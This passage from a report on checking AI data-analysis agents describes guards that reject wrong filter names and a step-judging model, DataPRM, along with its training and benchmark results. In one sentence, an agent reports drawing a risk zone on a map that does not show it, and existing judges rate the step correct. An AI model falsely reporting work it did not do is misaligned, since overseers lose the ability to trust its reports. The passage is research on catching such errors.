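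A guard that identifies the error can also help the agent reach the correct answer. Dip and colleagues gave agents documentation for nine real research databases, with one wrong filter name for each. Without a guard, agents gave the right count in 3.5% of runs. Rejecting any filter name that the database did not recognise raised this to 70.8%, because the agents could correct the name.

### Models that judge each step

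Rules like these cover only faults that someone can state exactly. Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, trained a language model to judge every step of an analysis instead. They first tested existing judges, most of them built for mathematics, and found two weaknesses:

- The judges missed silent errors. In one case, an agent reported drawing a 5.5 km risk zone around planned roads and saved the map. The zone was not visible on it, but the judge rated the step correct.
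- They punished useful exploration. An agent that guesses a column name gets an error message and can then look up the right name, yet the judges often gave such steps low scores even when the final answer was correct.

The new judge, DataPRM, can run its own code on the data before it scores a step. It gives 1 for a sound step, 0.5 for a mistake that the agent can correct from the resulting error message, and 0 for a mistake that ruins the analysis. Qiu and colleagues trained it on more than 7,000 examples, most of whose scores came from another language model. When people checked 100 of these scores, they agreed with 86.

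To test the judge, DataPRM, researchers had a large open model attempt each of 450 DABStep tasks 16 times and submitted the attempt that DataPRM rated highest. This gave 40.89% correct answers, 13 more tasks than the 38.00% from submitting the most common of the 16 answers. DataPRM has 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), but it did better than a mathematics judge with 72 billion, which reached 29.11%.

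Running code accounted for only part of this small gain. A version that judged by reasoning alone reached 38.89%, and one that could run code but had no middle score reached 39.77%. The mathematics judge also got worse as the number of attempts rose from eight to 16. With more attempts to choose from, a judge that misses silent errors has more chances to select a convincing but wrong analysis.

Qiu and colleagues also used DataPRM's scores as half of the reward when training a smaller agent. This agent outperformed one rewarded only for its final answers, which suggests that rewarding individual steps can help when the final answer alone gives too little feedback. They left out tasks that involve training models and making predictions, so the experiments do not show whether DataPRM can recognise a leaky feature or an unsound split.
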